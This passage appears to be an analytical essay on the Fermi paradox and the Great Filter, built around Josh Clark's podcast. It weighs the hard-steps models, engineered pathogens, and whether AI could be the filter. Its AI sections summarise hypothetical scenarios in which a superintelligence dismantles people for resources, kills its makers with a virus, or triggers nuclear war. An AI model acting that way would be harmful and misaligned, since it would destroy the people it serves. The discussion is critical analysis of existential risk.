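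Their model places much of the improbability in our past, but it doesn't rule out a filter ahead, because it leaves open how many civilisations fail for each one that expands. If those that don't expand last a million years on average, we can expect even one other to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if the chance of going on to expand is below about one in 10,000. We can expect one to be alive there now only if that chance is below about one in ten million. Hanson and colleagues say that such low chances "would bode badly for humanity's future". On this model, detecting a radio signal from a nearby civilisation that hasn't expanded would be much worse news than finding a microbe on Mars.

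### Were the steps hard at all?

The main challenge to all this comes from Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, which *Science Advances* published in February 2025. Carter had started from the coincidence that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, even though the pace of evolution has no obvious connection to a star's lifetime. If intelligence usually took much less time than that, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth, and Carter found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed us.

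Mills and colleagues propose that humans appeared late in Earth's history because there was too little oxygen earlier. People can't live permanently in air with less than about 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only the last 9 percent or so of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need far less, but even they probably couldn't have lived during the first half of that history. If Mills and colleagues are right, evolution may have moved fairly quickly once there was enough oxygen.

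The other main evidence for hard steps is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues answer that the first lineage to take a step may fill the available space and keep others from taking it, or that other lineages took it and died out without a trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had captured a photosynthetic bacterium and turned it into a working part only once, more than a billion years ago, but then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing around 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them.

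Mills and colleagues claim only to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it. They say that the Great Filter depends on that model, which seems wrong, since Hanson argues that an easy past makes a future filter more likely. They could better avoid that conclusion by questioning whether the sky is silent, since they note that astronomers have searched very little of it for signals. They also allow that Earth's starting conditions may have been unusual, which would put the filter behind us without any hard step in biology.

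Their case is weakest at the origin of life. Oxygen can't explain when life began, because life began without it, so they argue instead that the young Earth first had to cool and settle. In the made-up odds above, their case would mostly lower the 30 points for later steps. If they persuaded us to cut those to 10, the chance of a filter ahead would rise only from 10 percent to 12.5 percent.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) treats the criticism as having reduced the impact of the grabby-aliens model. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) defend a shorter list of two hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. Their argument is clearest for the code. Cells build proteins by reading genes, but the machinery that reads the genes is partly made of proteins. The code and the machinery depend on each other, so they had to become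 established together, and Prokopenko and colleagues argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads there. They think language posed a similar problem.

Both steps, the genetic code and language, are behind us, so the idea is good news if it is right. But it is a conjecture, with no estimate of how rarely evolution gets through these steps. It also complicates the Mars example, because a Martian organism without a genetic code would leave both steps as possible filters, and one with a code would still leave language.

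### Two possible signs of life

Mills and colleagues propose to test their view by studying the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If life rarely starts, signs of it should be rare. If it starts easily but seldom evolves the ability to make oxygen, we should see many planets with life but little oxygen in the air. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on the older planets.

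Nobody has enough data for that yet, but two possible signs of life elsewhere have been widely discussed. In September 2025, scientists working with NASA's Perseverance rover described a Martian mudstone with spots of iron minerals that microbes can produce on Earth. Chemistry without life might also produce them, and the rover can't determine whether life was involved. In April 2025, a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported hints of dimethyl sulphide, a gas that on Earth comes mostly from marine life, on the planet K2-18b. Other astronomers reanalysed the data and found the evidence too weak to support a detection.

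Neither claim is a good reason to move the filter. In the July 2026 Quanta Magazine interview, Kipping still regarded simple life as "a complete unknown" and said Mars might or might not have some beneath its surface. Confirmed life on K2-18b would be more informative than confirmed life on Mars. K2-18b is about 124 light-years away, so life there would almost certainly have started independently of ours, and the odds in the example would go to 75 and 25. For life on Mars, biologists would first have to rule out a common ancestor with life on Earth.

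## How the filter leads to technology and AI

In the third episode, Clark turns from the filter to the technologies that might be responsible for it. He makes the connection briefly in the episode notes for *The End Of The World with Josh Clark* (2018): "It looks like existential risks will be our filter." But he spends most of the episode arguing that we should worry about existential risks for reasons that don't depend on the Fermi paradox.

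Clark's figure for the lives at stake is 10¹⁶. To get it, suppose that Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and that each of them lives for about 100 years:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

That is more than a million times the number of people alive today. The estimate counts only people living on Earth, so humanity could have this future without reaching another star. Even if our chance of achieving that future were one in 200,000, the odds in the earlier example of a Galaxy full of failures, the expected number of future lives would be 50 billion, about six times the present population. This calculation assumes that it is a loss when people who might have existed never do. Some philosophers deny this, and for them the case for reducing existential risk has to rest mainly on the eight billion people already here.

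### Why trial and error fails

People usually learn to manage a dangerous technology by making mistakes with it. When a bridge falls down, engineers find out why and build the next ones better. Toby Ord and Sebastian Farquhar, another Oxford philosopher, explain in the series why this doesn't work for technologies that pose existential risks. Nobody would be left to learn from the first serious mistake, so humanity has to avoid ever making one.

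We also have no track record we can use to estimate the danger. Our species has never gone extinct, but that is true of any species that can look back over its history, even one that survived only by luck.

The filter could give Clark valuable evidence about existential risk, a field that has almost none. If the filter is ahead of us, many other civilisations have already reached our stage, and we see no sign of them because it stopped them. But this is evidence only if those civilisations existed, and Clark hasn't shown that they did.

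The alternative to trial and error is foresight, and Clark offers two encouraging examples in iHeartRadio's *Embracing Catastrophe*. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler described "gray goo", a swarm of microscopic robots that feed on plants, copy themselves and ruin the biosphere. Drexler has since said that only an obvious design flaw could produce it, but Clark thinks the warning gave designers something to plan against. In the second example, Paul and Anne Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in *The Population Bomb*, but researchers had begun working on better crops decades earlier, and Norman Borlaug's wheat helped prevent the worst of it.

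Neither example quite meets the need. Nobody has built the robots, so we don't know whether the warning worked. Borlaug bred wheat by trial and error, which he could do because a failed crop doesn't threaten human survival.

### Existential risks and filters are different things

Clark uses a chart of Bostrom's to separate existential risks from ordinary disasters. It sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and severity. In Bostrom's 2002 version, a stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

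In the eighth episode, Clark describes three ways besides extinction to end up in that corner, all from Bostrom. They differ in whether an astronomer on another planet would notice anything.

| Kind of catastrophe | Example | Would the sky stay silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | An engineered pathogen kills everyone | Yes, unless machines carry on |
| Permanent stagnation | A virus leaves survivors who can't solve complex problems | Yes |
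| Subsequent ruination | Gray goo, after a period of enjoying the technology | Only if ruin comes before anyone spreads |
| Flawed realisation | A superintelligent algorithm runs amok | Only if the algorithm doesn't spread |

Clark conflates existential risks with the Great Filter when he calls them our filter, because some existential catastrophes would still leave something from Earth free to spread visibly through space.

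Clark expects the danger to last until technological maturity, when we have our inventions under control. He hopes we will get there within a century or two, but until then a single accident could make everyone else's caution useless. He therefore considers what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making process at the top. Clark imagines an Existential Risks Commission that could overrule any country, watch every scientist, company and government, and perhaps disband the world's armies.

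He acknowledges that the commission could become a permanent dictatorship, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. If it also forbade anyone to leave Earth, it would act as a filter.

### Clark's case about AI

The fifth episode is about an AI that can improve its own design. Each improvement might make it better at finding the next one, until it became a superintelligence, far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. Clark worries that such a machine would be indifferent to us. He uses Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and which takes apart everything within reach, including people, to use the atoms. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the AI care about humans, and nobody knows how.

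The episode never mentions the Great Filter, and the argument doesn't need it.

Clark said in 2018 that self-improving AI "remains theoretical". That is out of date, because AI developers now use their own models for a good part of the work of improving AI, though people still assign the tasks.

Clark went further in his 2019 interview on StarTalk. Asked for the biggest existential risk, he said that people who study the subject say "across the board" that it is probably AI, and that they had convinced him. His reason was that AI had improved very quickly since researchers began building neural networks that learn on their own, which he dated to about 2006, while work on making AI friendly wasn't keeping up. He also warned against assuming that friendliness would come automatically with intelligence. Neil deGrasse Tyson had been going to say asteroids, but preferred Clark's answer.

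The agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it sounds. The experts Clark meant were people who warn about existential risks, and he had relied heavily on one of them, Bostrom.

Later in the interview, Clark said "the entire point of the podcast" was that we might accidentally wipe ourselves out with our own intelligence, and went straight on to the filter. He never quite said that AI is the filter, though a listener could easily conclude that it is. There is a serious objection to that idea.

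### Could an AI be the filter?

Katja Grace, a researcher who has written several pieces on the filter, stated the objection in the title of a blog post, *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. (Our light cone here is the region of space that anything leaving Earth could ever reach.) An AI that kills its makers and then spreads through space changes who does the spreading but doesn't stop it, and we should be able to see that spread.

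The problem appears in Clark's own AI episode, which includes a clip of Bostrom describing a paperclip maker that sends out space probes. That scenario fails the "only one exception" test that Clark applied to living aliens, because a single such machine, built early enough, would have broken the silence.

*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) argues that a sufficiently powerful AI will tend to expand and gather resources to achieve its goal, whatever that is, unless its designers carefully prevent this.

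*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that, unless we are unique, something must stop civilisations from growing without limit. It might be self-annihilation, but it can't be an AI that devours everything, so there is no good reason to worry about that sort of AI. The objection doesn't hold if we are unique, because then nobody has ever built such an AI before, and we can learn nothing from the empty sky about what ours would do.

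Speed matters too. Hanson and colleagues point out that if expanding civilisations moved slowly, many of them would look large in our sky, so any that exist must expand very fast. The reason is that light from a civilisation at distance D reaches us after a time D/c, and the civilisation itself, moving at speed v, arrives after D/v. We therefore have

D/v − D/c

in which to see it coming. From a billion light-years away, that is a billion years if it travels at half the speed of light, but only about ten million if it travels at 99 percent. A few fast AIs could be on their way now without our having seen them.

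This doesn't rescue the idea that AI is the usual fate of civilisations. If thousands of civilisations in every galaxy had ended this way, we should see the results in many of the nearer galaxies, whose light left them only millions of years ago. (Our own Galaxy is a poorer test, since we probably wouldn't have evolved in it if an AI had got here first.)

### Garrett's case for AI

The astronomer Michael Garrett takes the other side. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, had already put the idea to the intelligence services, and Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, worked it into a calculation. Garrett assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Galaxy and that all of them develop AI early. AI improves much faster than space travel, so superintelligence arrives while a civilisation still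 has only one planet, and one disaster can finish it. He puts the time for which a civilisation communicates, L, at 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, the number of civilisations we could hear is

N ≈ 0.01 × L,

or one or two in the whole Galaxy at any time. That fits the failure of radio searches.

AI doesn't explain why no civilisation has spread. On Garrett's figures, a new civilisation appears every hundred years, which makes 100 million over ten billion years. AI would have to destroy practically all of them before anything left its home planet. That total also depends heavily on his optimistic values. Garrett notes that biologists prefer values many orders of magnitude lower, in which case there may be no other civilisations for AI to have destroyed.

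Garrett also concedes that machines would be well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. Since we see no sign of this, he suggests that the machines perish as well. He describes two ways for a civilisation to die. In the first, rival powers hand military decisions to AI, a conflict escalates faster than anyone intended, and a nuclear war destroys both people and machines. In the second, a superintelligence kills its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus. That leaves the superintelligence in charge of the planet, and Garrett doesn't explain why we would then see no sign of it. His argument therefore depends on AI triggering a nuclear war that leaves no survivors who could rebuild.

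### An AI that keeps quiet

An AI might destroy its makers and then stop working soon afterwards because it still depended on power stations and chip factories run by people. This is possible, but for it to explain the Great Filter, nearly every civilisation would have to build an AI that could kill everyone but couldn't maintain itself, and would have to do so before building a more capable one.

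*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) describes a gentler version, in which contraception shrinks the population until nobody is left. Machines do more and more of the work, but they never become conscious, and they stop once they have no users. Dougan even infers that machines will not become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. That doesn't follow, because bacteria have colonised most of the Earth, presumably without being conscious. A machine that can copy itself and find fuel could spread without consciousness too.

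A filter that strikes after a civilisation has developed self-copying probes is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox, as *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes, because the probes carry on without their makers.

Perhaps an AI could spread but would see no point in it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports a 2026 proposal of this kind by Sergei Popov. He suggests that civilisations will leave their biggest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would reject expansion if the only motives for it were prestige or romance.

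Ivliev replies that there are sober motives as well, such as keeping copies of a civilisation's life and knowledge somewhere safe. Sending probes would also take little energy. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of the speed of light needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the solar energy that falls on a square kilometre of collector near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would reach the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light-years. He concludes that no old, stable civilisation within reach of us ever reached the point of running its own robotic industry in space, and places the filter before that point.

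But Ivliev also expects the probes to be small and inconspicuous, which undermines his conclusion. Astronomers could easily miss a dead ten-kilogram object among the asteroids. If expansion is as hard to notice as he thinks, we can't yet say that it hasn't happened.

Garrett has since moved towards the idea that advanced machines may be invisible to us. In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) supposes that we can detect a technology only until it has improved by a factor of a million, which takes 20 doublings. If a civilisation's technology doubles every 25 years, we have about 500 years to notice it. If it doubles every year, as it might under a superintelligence, we have 20 years. After that, the civilisation may last for ages without our being able to detect it. He calls this a "transcendence filter", though it isn't a filter in Hanson's sense, because nothing has stopped the civilisation.

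In the 2024 paper, AI destroys civilisations, while in the 2025 paper it makes them undetectable to us, and the silence we observe is consistent with either idea. The later idea explains the absence of radio signals better than the absence of visible engineering, because Garrett accepts that swarms of solar collectors could last for millions of years and give off detectable heat.

All of these quiet machines are quite different from the AI in Clark's fifth episode, which is dangerous because it always needs more material. The more seriously we take that danger, the harder it is to explain why we have seen no sign of an earlier AI like it, so the risk Clark considers largest is also one of his worst candidates for the filter.

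### Pathogens

An engineered pathogen that wiped out a civilization would leave silence, because a virus, unlike a paperclip-making AI, doesn't build space probes. Any species that learns enough biology to cure its diseases can probably also make them worse, so the danger may be universal. Clark's sixth episode is about this kind of research, which goes on in an unknown number of laboratories.

A disease would have difficulty killing everybody. In Clark's account, the 1918 flu killed 50 million people in four months, but that was less than 3 percent of the world's population. A disease that killed 99.9 percent of us would leave eight million people, roughly as many as were alive when farming began, and their descendants would have a very long time to recover. Other intelligent species might live in more scattered groups or have bodies that resist infection better. And if a civilisation already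 had machines that could maintain themselves, a plague wouldn't stop the machines.

*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) states that a filter of this sort has to work "with near certainty throughout the universe". It proposes that no single danger does, and that civilisations succumb to the combined risk from many dangers over time. This is more believable than a single danger that destroys almost every civilisation, but the combined risk would have to be high. Suppose that a civilisation needs 1,000 years to begin spreading, and that only one in 100 million manages it. The dangers together would then have to destroy about 84 percent of the remaining civilisations in every century. If it needs 10,000 years, the figure falls to 17 percent, which is still a far higher risk than our own history suggests.

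### The ending and the epilogue

Clark returns to the filter in the ninth episode, *End* (2018). He opens by saying that we hold the fate of the human race in our hands and that, if we are alone, the fate of intelligent life may depend on us too. He proposes a popular movement behind "science done right", which he hopes will get us through the filter.

This is sensible advice about existential risks, but it has a problem as a way through a Great Filter. If millions of civilisations reached our stage and none spread, some of them presumably saw the danger, publicised it and formed movements against it, and still failed. Clark's hope makes more sense if the danger is an ordinary one that careful civilisations can survive.

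In the epilogue he offers a completely different explanation for the silence: we may be living in a computer simulation, and whoever made it may not have included any aliens. In *Simulation Argument* (2019), a printed extract, Clark reasons from the computer game *The Sims*, which sold 125 million copies in ten years. If our descendants bought as many simulations of their ancestors, there would be 125 million simulated worlds and one real one, so the chance that ours is real would be about one in 125 million. Even a single simulation would make the odds fifty-fifty. (The extract gives the chance that we are simulated as 99.999992 percent, which is one nine short.)

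Clark says all this depends on whether we "make it through the Great Filter". Somebody has to survive long enough to run the simulations, and on StarTalk he gave us a very low chance of doing so.

The epilogue also bears on an argument that would have helped Clark earlier. *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) starts from the self-indication assumption, the principle that we should consider a possible world more likely the more observers it contains. Of the two versions of our Galaxy compared earlier, the one with the filter behind us had an expected 0.2 civilisations at our stage, and the one with the filter ahead had 200,000. Under this assumption, even starting odds between them become a million to one in favour of the filter being ahead. Combined with Grace's point about AI, this would mean that something is very likely to stop us, but probably not an AI that spreads.

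*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that simulations undermine the calculation. One civilisation that got through the filter could simulate far more people in our apparent position than all the doomed civilisations ever contained. The self-indication assumption would then favour worlds in which some civilisation survives. Many philosophers reject the assumption anyway, because anyone who accepts it must be almost certain, before looking at any of the universe, that it is enormously crowded.
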